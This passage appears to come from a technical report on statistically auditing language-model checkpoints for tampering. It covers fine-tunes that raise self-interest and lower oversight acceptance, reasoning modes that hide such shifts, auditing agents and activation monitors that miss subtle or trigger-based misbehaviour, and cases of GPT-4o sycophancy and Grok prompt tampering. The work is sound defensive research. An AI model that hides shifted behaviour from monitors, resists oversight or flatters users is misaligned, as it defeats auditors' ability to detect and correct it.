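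These counts fit a 5% false-positive rate, but two out of 40 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.6% to 17%. An auditor can run many more null comparisons by repeatedly drawing small samples from a large stock of stored answers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, stored 10,000 outputs per prompt and ran 1,000 null tests on each model, enough to measure a 5% rate to within about 1.4 percentage points.

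Null comparisons can't reveal a bad grader. A grader that labeled every answer safe would pass every null comparison, because it would make the same mistakes on both sets of answers.

Comparing two models that should behave identically can reveal software faults, provided that one of them goes through the same steps as the suspect model. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) studied methods that make models cheaper to run. One method, speculative decoding, lets a small model propose tokens and the full model accept or reject them. Under the standard acceptance rule, answers have the same probabilities as the full model's, so any real difference in quality must come from a software fault. During development, this comparison exposed two defects that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality. An auditor could similarly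 pass A through every step that B goes through, from file conversion to grading.

Differences between servers require a separate null comparison, because two samples from one server can't reveal them. In the October study, Kaplan's readings of the unmodified Qwen differed by up to about 3 points between server instances. One gap of 2.8 points had an interval that excluded zero, but it shrank to 0.3 points when Kaplan set aside replies that took no position on the question, so the scoring of those replies may explain much of it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also found large differences between instances of the same model, even at a reputable provider.

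### Fine-tunes with a known share of harmful advice

Kaplan created shifts of increasing strength by fine-tuning both models on answers to 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same. Most comparisons used a version fine-tuned only on correct answers as the reference, so that the effect of fine-tuning itself would largely cancel out.

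Kaplan measured two things besides the self-interest metric described earlier. The first was oversight acceptance, which is whether a model accepts being stopped or modified without claiming a right to refuse. Like the self-interest metric, it uses 30 questions, each in six paraphrases. The second was the refusal rate on 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark. The confidence intervals account for the fact that answers to paraphrases of the same question are related.

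Kaplan had picked self-interest and oversight after a preliminary run on seven behaviors with 47 questions. In that run, the overall score of the fully harmful fine-tune fell by only 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4, so an auditor who looked only at that score would have passed the model. Self-interest fell by about 18 points and oversight by about 16, although the oversight result was borderline. Kaplan then wrote new questions for the two behaviors, and self-interest still fell by 12 points.

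The table gives the MDE in percentage points for comparisons that showed little or no shift.

| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: 75% harmful vs. correct answers | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Unmodified Qwen, reasoning on: 100 harmful vs. 100 correct exchanges in the prompt | 2.5 | 5.2 | 11.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: correct answers vs. unmodified | 6.5 | 8.6 | 23.3 |
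| Qwen, reasoning off: 25% harmful vs. correct answers | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama: correct answers vs. unmodified | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |
| Llama: prudent financial advice vs. correct medical answers | 8.3 | 7.6 | 20.5 |

The differences mostly reflect how consistently each model answers. With reasoning on, Qwen gives the aligned answer to about 95% of the self-interest prompts, so its scores vary little. The rate is about 85% with reasoning off and 63% for Llama. In those noisier cases, detecting a five-point shift on self-interest would take 50 to 140 questions instead of 30. The harmful-request metric is the least precise because it has only 35 questions and no paraphrases.

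The grader contributed 2% to 16% of the variance of a single paired comparison on self-interest, and random variation in the models' answers contributed most of the rest. Kaplan concludes that more questions would help far more than a better grader. Sampling more answers to the same questions would also help, but sometimes only a little. For the 75% fine-tune with reasoning off, related paraphrases multiplied the variance of the average by 2.4, so the models' randomness accounts for only about a third of it. Reducing the rest requires new questions.

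### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Kaplan tested the same Qwen fine-tunes with reasoning on and off. The first three columns of results show the change, in points, in the share of aligned self-interest answers relative to the fine-tune on correct answers. The last two show how often Qwen gave harmful answers to 240 medical questions that were not in its training data.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama | Harmful medical advice, reasoning on | Harmful medical advice, reasoning off |
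|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not trained | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not trained | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 7% | 54% |

At a harmful share of 75%, the shift with the same weights was 1.2 points with reasoning on, which was too small to detect, and 30 points with reasoning off. Ratings of the answers by a separate grader, on a scale from 1 to 7, also showed practically no change with reasoning on.

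The test missed the change with reasoning on, where the MDE was about three points, but not with reasoning off, where it was about eight. The shift was almost absent with reasoning on, so an auditor who chose that mode for its precision would have had little chance of finding it, despite the test's high power. An MDE applies only to the tested setting, including its reasoning mode, prompts and sampling. Testing both modes with a Bonferroni correction raises the MDE in each by only about 10%, a small loss of precision for covering a mode that users may switch to.

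Readings of the model's internal state suggest that the change was already in the weights at 75%. Kaplan used a method from *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026), which measures how far a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) have moved along directions associated with traits such as power-seeking. At a harmful share of 75%, the power-seeking reading and self-interest with reasoning off had each moved 71% as far as they did at 100%. But training on correct advice alone moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as the harmful answers then moved it, so a large reading doesn't by itself indicate harm.

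A small amount of reasoning was enough to hide most of the shift. In a separate experiment, Kaplan cut off the reasoning after a fixed number of tokens:

| Reasoning limit (tokens) | Shift at 75% harmful (points) | Shift at 100% harmful (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20.9 | −39.8 |
| 256 | −4.7 | −20.4 |
| 1,024 | −1.7 | −15.6 |
| 4,096 | −4.4 | −16.9 |

The 4.4-point shift at the longest limit was detectable, unlike the 1.2-point shift in the main experiment. The main experiment discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again, and Kaplan suspects that this removed some of the answers that had shifted most. An auditor should therefore decide in advance how to handle unfinished replies and report how many there were. Even the model fine-tuned on correct advice ran out of tokens at least once on 30% of the prompts, while the unmodified model almost never did.

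Kaplan offers three possible explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may restore the influence of the original safety training. Or reasoning may bring all versions so close to 100% aligned that there is little room for a difference.

The third explanation can't account for most of the effect. With reasoning off, the 75% fine-tune cut the odds of an aligned answer by a factor of about 5.3. If the odds had fallen by the same factor with reasoning on, the aligned rate would have dropped by about 12 points, which the test would have detected easily. Kaplan also replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of meaningless filler. With filler, the shift from the 75% fine-tune was 15 points, compared with 23 with no reasoning and 5 with the model's own reasoning. The content of the reasoning therefore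 probably matters, but that comparison was exploratory, and the evidence that filler hid any of the shift was weak.

Effect size also varied with the setting in Kaplan's earlier study of ways to run models with less computation. In previous tests, two versions of Qwen that skipped some layers had lost 0.59 and 1.05 points on a seven-point quality scale. The new test detected both losses, but they were about twice as large as predicted because the test sampled answers randomly and included harder mathematics problems. One method of skipping layers lowered quality by 0.7 points on English prose and by 2.5 points on multi-step mathematics.

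### How well the trial confirms the stated MDE

Kaplan's trial shows that the test detects large shifts, but gives much less evidence about shifts near the stated MDE of three points. In the main experiment with reasoning on, each medical fine-tune shifted self-interest by either at most 2.3 points or at least 8.7. A fine-tune on risky financial advice scored an intermediate 6.1 points below one on prudent advice, but the difference was no longer significant when Kaplan excluded replies that took no position. Kaplan also calculated the 80% power from the standard error and compared each fine-tune only once. Measuring power directly requires repeated tests of the same alteration, which Richter and colleagues ran on their altered checkpoints.

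The three-point minimum detectable effect (MDE) is probably too low for a real shift. It comes from a comparison with almost no change, where the standard error was about 1.1 points. At a harmful share of 90%, the interval implies a standard error of 2.4 points, because the answers had become less consistent and some questions had moved more than others. Interpolating between the two standard errors gives an MDE closer to five points.

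Only three fine-tunes were repeated with a new training seed. Their self-interest results differed by 0.3, 1.1 and 5.3 points between the original and the repeat, and each pair agreed within its intervals. Three pairs are too few to establish how much results vary between training runs. The stated MDEs leave out this variation, so they apply to whether two fixed checkpoints behave differently.

Both models are also small, with 8 to 9 billion parameters, and it is unknown whether reasoning hides a shift as completely in a frontier model. The study didn't test an updated commercial model.

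Two grader models also rated the questions about 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test rather than a user. Answers to the most test-like self-interest questions shifted as much as answers to the others, which is mildly reassuring about these models but is little evidence about a model that recognizes tests and deliberately hides its behavior. Nobody in this trial was trying to evade the auditor, and the harmful share was known, which made it easy to choose a matching reference, so detection rates against an insider could be much lower.

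### Detection rates in other trials

In Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, an AI agent audited eight harmful and five benign fine-tunes of OpenAI's models, 20 times each, and gave every audit a risk score. The detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate depended heavily on the agent's tools:

| What the agent could use | Harmful fine-tunes detected |
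|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| A standard benchmark of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| All tools, including tailored benchmarks | 56.2% |

Several of the harmful models misbehaved only in response to particular inputs, and reading the training data helped the agent work out which inputs those were. The 1.4% result shows that questioning achieves little when the auditor doesn't know what to ask. A checkpoint comparison could exceed that figure, because the agent asked relatively few questions and judged the answers informally.

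The false-positive rate in this trial is also uncertain. Each set of tools was tested in 100 audits of benign models, so a rate of 1% means one false alarm. Those audits covered only five models, some of which had become slightly less safe by accident. One set of tools detected 4.2% of harmful fine-tunes at a 1% false-positive rate and 59.5% at 5%, so a few high scores for benign models had a large effect on the detection rate.

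Nghiem and colleagues report much better figures for their internal monitor. They calibrated it on four kinds of training data and tested it on 468 checkpoints from three other kinds. It missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. However, the 468 checkpoints came from only 36 training runs, and neighboring checkpoints in a run are alike, so they provide less evidence than 468 independent checkpoints would. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned. Many of these models were far above that threshold, so the miss rate is weak evidence of how well the monitor detects small shifts.

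Internal methods may still give an earlier warning than a small behavioral test. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that an internal feature sometimes predicted misalignment before answers to 44 test prompts revealed it. This could be partly because a test with 44 prompts has low power. If 2% of a model's answers were misaligned, a test with one answer per prompt would have a 41% chance of finding none.

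Other trials test whether a model has changed at all. Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five models by fine-tuning, adding noise to the weights or removing some weights, and varied the strength of each alteration by factors of two. Their detector sends a one-letter prompt and tracks the probabilities of the first token of the reply. AUC is the probability that a comparison with an altered model scores higher than a null comparison, so 0.5 is chance. The detector's AUC averaged 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test using 100 algebra questions.

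An AUC is hard to compare with a power figure. If the scores follow two normal distributions with equal variance, an AUC of 0.9 corresponds to a power of about 57% at a one-sided 5% false-positive rate, and 80% power requires an AUC of about 0.96. An average over many alterations also depends on how many easily detected ones the designers included.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) extends this trial to nine models and smaller alterations. It uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely, so a tiny change in the weights can change which is more likely. The method detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87. This sensitivity helps a customer who wants to know whether a provider has changed a model. An auditor comparing A with B, however, already knows that the weights differ, and the method would also flag a clean rerun. The auditor could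 still use these methods to confirm that a server is running the right checkpoint.

*API-TAIL* (2026) has a better design for measuring power. It tests whether a provider secretly answers some requests with another model, so the strength of the alteration is the share of requests the other model answers. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model and answered 10% of requests, power in three settings ranged from 33% to 69% with 200 requests and from 62% to 93% with 400. In a fourth setting, with long answers from the developer's own platform, power never exceeded 7%, regardless of the share of requests substituted or the total number of requests.

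An auditor can also plant a shift of known size without training a model. For the medical assistant, the auditor would collect two sets of answers from A and, in one of them, replace a random 2.2% with answers that experts have labeled harmful. Since a tenth of the replaced answers would have been harmful anyway, the rate rises by two points on average. Repeating this 500 times with fresh draws of questions and answers would measure a power of 80% to within about 3.5 points. The planted answers should resemble the subtle mistakes that a real alteration might cause, because a grader will catch obvious ones too easily. This procedure tests the grader and the statistics, but testing whether the questions would draw out harmful answers requires a model altered by training.

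## Telling a deliberate shift from an ordinary update

In the trials just described, the researchers knew what caused the shifts they found because they had altered the models. An auditor who finds a significant difference between A and B knows only that the two behave differently. Someone may have tampered with the training, but ordinary updates also change behavior, sometimes by a lot.

### A large shift that nobody intended

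OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) documents an update that made GPT-4o more flattering. The company began releasing it on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

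OpenAI had put the update through four kinds of test before release:

| Test | What it measured |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness |
| Expert spot checks | How the model felt to experienced staff |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health |
| Small trial with real users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns |

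None of OpenAI's tests tracked flattery, so low power wasn't the problem. More offline questions would have measured other behaviors more precisely. A larger user trial might even have made OpenAI more confident in a bad update, since users seemed to like the model, perhaps partly because it flattered them. The only warning came from some expert testers, who said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI overruled them because the users' ratings were good.

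A before-and-after comparison of flattery scores would probably have caught such a noticeable shift, but not its cause. OpenAI's early assessment is that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined badly. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. An insider who wanted a more flattering model could have made the same changes on purpose and produced the same scores.

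Smaller ordinary changes also become statistically significant if the auditor asks enough questions. *NLPStatTest* (2020) quotes the psychologist Jacob Cohen's remark that the null hypothesis, taken literally, is "always false in the real world". Given the noise in the medical assistant's pilot run, about 41,000 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a half-point change.

A new training seed alone can produce a difference between models, as it did with the models that check microscope slides. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) found a significant difference between seeds for one of two language model designs.

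### Training with and without the suspect data

Suppose the training log for B lists a batch of medical answers from a new contractor, and the auditor suspects that the batch raised the rate of harmful advice. The auditor can test this with the paired design that Sellam and colleagues describe. The auditor trains models from A with and without the batch, using the same set of training seeds for both versions and keeping everything else equal. The average difference in the rate of harmful advice between the two groups estimates the batch's effect.

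Keeping everything else equal takes some care, because removing data also shortens training and can change the order of the remaining examples. *LoRIF* (2026) measured how removing single examples from training affected a small model, GPT-2. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one example, for 2,550 runs in total. Runs with the same seed had the same starting weights and order of examples. Removing an example left its batch with seven examples instead of eight, so the later batches stayed the same. It is better to replace a large set of suspect data with trusted answers to the same questions, as in Kaplan's fine-tune on correct advice.

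With J seeds per version, n questions that every model answers, and K answers per question, the variance of the estimated effect is approximately

Var(estimated effect) = 2τ²(1 − c)/J + V/n + W/(nKJ)

- τ² is the variance of the run noise, which the auditor can estimate from runs within each group.
- c is the correlation between the run noise of two models that share a seed.
- V is the variance, across questions, of the batch's effect.
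- W is the sampling noise in the difference between two models' answers. The pilot run gives rough values for V and W.

Asking a model more questions doesn't reduce the τ² term. The questions all share the model's single training run, so their training noise is correlated, as *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes.

Sharing seeds may not help much. Chang and colleagues found that pre-training runs with the same seed were barely more alike than runs with different seeds, so an auditor should plan for a c of zero. The table assumes a c of zero, a τ of one point, and 2,000 questions with one answer each. The MDEs account for the need to estimate run noise from the same runs.

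| Seeds per version | Training runs | Standard error (points) | MDE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.96 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.75 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.56 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 40 | 0.42 | 1.2 |

A test of B alone can never reliably detect a shift below 2.8τ, here 2.8 points. This comparison can reliably detect smaller shifts because it averages run noise in both groups. With five seeds per version, the MDE is 2.4 points. Using ten times as many questions would lower it to 2.1, while doubling the seeds would lower it to 1.6.

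A significant result shows that the batch changes the metric when combined with the rest of the data. *DATE-LM* (2025) used a similar approach on models trained on planted false facts, such as text with "Italy" changed to "Canada". After it removed the ten training examples that seemed most influential for each fact and retrained the models, they repeated the false facts less often. It averaged five rounds of answers, which reduces sampling noise but not run noise.

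Tracing a shift to one training example is usually much harder. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) found in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* that noise from the starting weights and batch composition is often larger than a single example's influence.

Testing one component at a time can also mislead. If changes are harmful only in combination, as OpenAI suspects for GPT-4o, adding each one to A separately will show little. If two batches both train the model to give the same bad advice, removing one may change little because the other remains. With two suspect batches, the auditor should train four versions: one with neither batch, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with both.

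None of this reveals a motive. A contractor who misread the instructions, a script that swapped two labels and an insider acting deliberately could all produce the same training file, with the same effect on the model.

### Records of who changed what

An auditor needs records to find out who changed the training and why. Data provenance shows where each file came from and who edited it. Change logs show the origin and editors of the recipe, the reward signals and the filters, and access logs show who could have made a change without recording it. An insider may be able to edit these records, so the developer should keep a copy that the training team can't alter.

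In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* quotes xAI's statement, which dates an unauthorized change to about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports xAI's claim that someone had circumvented its code review for prompt changes. This is the company's own account, but it is based on an investigation of the change rather than a behavioral test. The change seems to have been in Grok's prompt. If so, comparing checkpoints without that prompt would have missed it.

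Records can also point to an innocent cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins and similar creatures far too often. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI found that a "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions. The reward signal for that personality favored answers with creature words in 76.2% of the data sets that OpenAI checked. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, which suggests that the behavior had spread from that setting to the rest. Comparing checkpoints could have revealed the increase, but finding the reward signal required access to the training records.

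Missing records can make a change impossible to explain. When Facchini first tested GPT-4.1, the software didn't log which model the server reported using, and a year later OpenAI's usage history no longer went back that far. Facchini could show that the answers had changed, but not whether OpenAI had replaced the model or altered how it ran.

### How often a flag is right

When deliberate shifts are rare, most of a test's flags can be wrong even if its false-positive rate is only 5%. Suppose one checkpoint in 200 carries an implanted shift and the test has 80% power. Among 20,000 checkpoints, 100 carry a shift, and the test flags 80 of them. It also flags 995 of the 19,900 clean ones (5%). Only 80 of the 1,075 flags, about 7%, are correct.

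At the 0.1% level, false alarms fall to about 20, so 80% of the flags are right if power stays at 80%. To keep that power, the auditor needs about 2.2 times as many questions, or 2,500 instead of 1,160 for the medical assistant's paired test. Without the extra questions, power falls to 31%, so the test misses more than two thirds of the implanted shifts, and about 61% of its flags are right.

These figures assume that a clean checkpoint has no real shift. Suppose instead that in one out of ten clean checkpoints, ordinary updates move the metric as far as an insider would. The test then flags 80% of those checkpoints, which adds about 1,600 flags. The share of flags that indicate tampering falls to 3% at the 5% level and 5% at the 0.1% level. A stricter threshold hardly helps because these shifts are real rather than sampling noise.

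The share of checkpoints with an implanted shift is a guess. The table shows how much the results depend on it when power is held at 80%.

| Checkpoints with an implanted shift | Flags that are right, 5% level | Flags that are right, 0.1% level | Same, if one clean checkpoint in ten also shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 46% | 98% | 34% |
| 1 in 200 | 7% | 80% | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.8% | 29% | 0.5% |

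A flag therefore justifies an investigation but not an accusation. Clean reruns can show whether the documented update explains the shift. If it does not, the auditor can look for suspect data and run the controlled comparison.

### What a clean result rules out

Now suppose the auditor asks both checkpoints only 300 questions. The rate of harmful advice rises by one point, with a p-value of 0.63. The standard error is 2.1 points, and the 90% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.4 points to a rise of 4.4. It would be wrong to report that B is unchanged, because the true rate could have risen from 10% to 14%.

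To claim that nothing important changed, the auditor needs an equivalence test. The usual method is the two one-sided tests procedure, which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains in a widely used introduction:

1. Before testing, choose a margin, the smallest shift that would matter. Here it is two points, which puts the equivalence bounds at −2 and +2.
2. Test the hypothesis that the true rate rose by two points or more. In the example, the p-value is 0.32.
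3. Test the hypothesis that it fell by two points or more. The p-value is 0.07.
4. Conclude that the checkpoints are equivalent only if both p-values are below 5%.

Neither is, so the result is inconclusive. This is the same as checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely within the margin, as Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) point out in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*. The end of the interval farther from zero, here 4.4 points, is the largest shift the test hasn't ruled out. Kaplan recommends reporting this kind of figure with every clean result.

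If the rate has not changed, about 2,800 questions give an 80% chance of showing that the two checkpoints differ by less than two points. If the ordinary update has raised the rate by one point, the same chance requires about 8,000 questions, because the true difference is closer to the two-point margin.

A difference can be statistically significant yet small enough to count as equivalent. If the auditor had measured the same one-point rise on 10,000 questions, the 90% interval would run from 0.4 to 1.6 points, which excludes zero but stays within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026) reports this for four models that solved puzzles in English and Korean. Their scores differed significantly between the languages, but by at most 4.8 points, within a margin of 10. That margin would be far too wide for the medical assistant, because its rate of harmful advice could nearly double and still count as equivalent.

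Margins from other fields can be unsuitable too. Tomek and colleagues cite the rule for showing that two drugs reach similar levels in the body, which allows ratios between 0.80 and 1.25. If the earlier checkpoint gave harmful advice 10% of the time, the same rule would allow any rate from 8% to 12.5% in the later one. The auditor should base the margin on the harm a shift could do, and set it before seeing the results.

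Facchini's study shows that a non-significant result can be weak evidence of no change. In 2025, GPT-4.1 recommended investing 0.30 standard deviations more in founders with French names than in those with White American names. A year later, that gap was zero. After correction, the change was significant when Facchini treated each answer as a separate observation, but not when the answers were clustered by founder name. Equivalence tests ruled out a change of 0.20 standard deviations for only five of the nine effects, and a change of 0.10 for none.

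The tolerance in the test by Richter and colleagues looks like an equivalence margin but works the other way round. Their null hypothesis is that the shift is within the tolerance, so a test with too few prompts will usually miss a larger shift. An equivalence test assumes that the shift exceeds the margin, and the auditor has to collect enough data to reject that assumption.

To claim that 100 metrics are all equivalent, an auditor needs every one of them to pass an equivalence test. The auditor doesn't have to correct for multiple tests, because the claim is false only if at least one metric has shifted too far, and that metric has at most a 5% chance of passing. But each unchanged metric needs a very high chance of passing for all of them to be likely to pass. For 100 unchanged, independent metrics with a two-point margin, an 80% chance of passing them all takes about 7,200 questions per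 metric, compared with 2,800 for the same chance of passing a single metric. Even then, the claim covers only the behaviors those metrics measure. For example, GPT-4o could have passed an equivalence test on mathematics while its flattery increased.

### Why the first estimate is usually too large

Noise tends to exaggerate the shifts that reach significance, especially when power is low. The table shows the average exaggeration for the medical assistant's paired test with 1,160 questions, where the standard error is 0.71 points.

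| True shift (points) | Power | Average size of flagged estimates (points) | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% | 1.7 | 3.5 times |
| 1 | 29% | 1.8 | 1.8 times |
| 2 | 80% | 2.2 | 1.1 times |
| 3 | 99% | 3.0 | 1.0 times |

*Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* gives a similar ratio, about 3.5 at 10% power, but attributes only part of it to selection. Because the ratio uses the size of each estimate without its direction, it would be about 1.4 even if researchers counted every result. When the true shift is a rise of half a point, about 4% of the flagged estimates wrongly show a fall.

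The auditor should therefore remeasure a flagged shift on fresh questions and leave the first result out of the new estimate, as when confirming a screened metric. In the example with one implanted shift in 200 checkpoints and no ordinary shifts, a second test at the 5% level with 80% power also raises the share of correct flags from 7% to 56%.

The first estimate is a poor basis for deciding how many questions the repeat needs. If the true shift is one point but the first estimate was 1.8, an auditor who plans for the larger shift might use about 1,400 questions. The repeat would then have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the real shift. It is safer to plan for the smallest shift that would matter.

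Testing A and B on fresh questions gives an unbiased estimate of how much they differ, but not of how much of that difference someone implanted. If the auditor flagged B partly because its training run happened to produce a high rate of harmful advice, that rate will still be high on new questions. To estimate the effect of a suspect batch without this bias, the auditor has to train new models with and without the batch and leave B out of the average.
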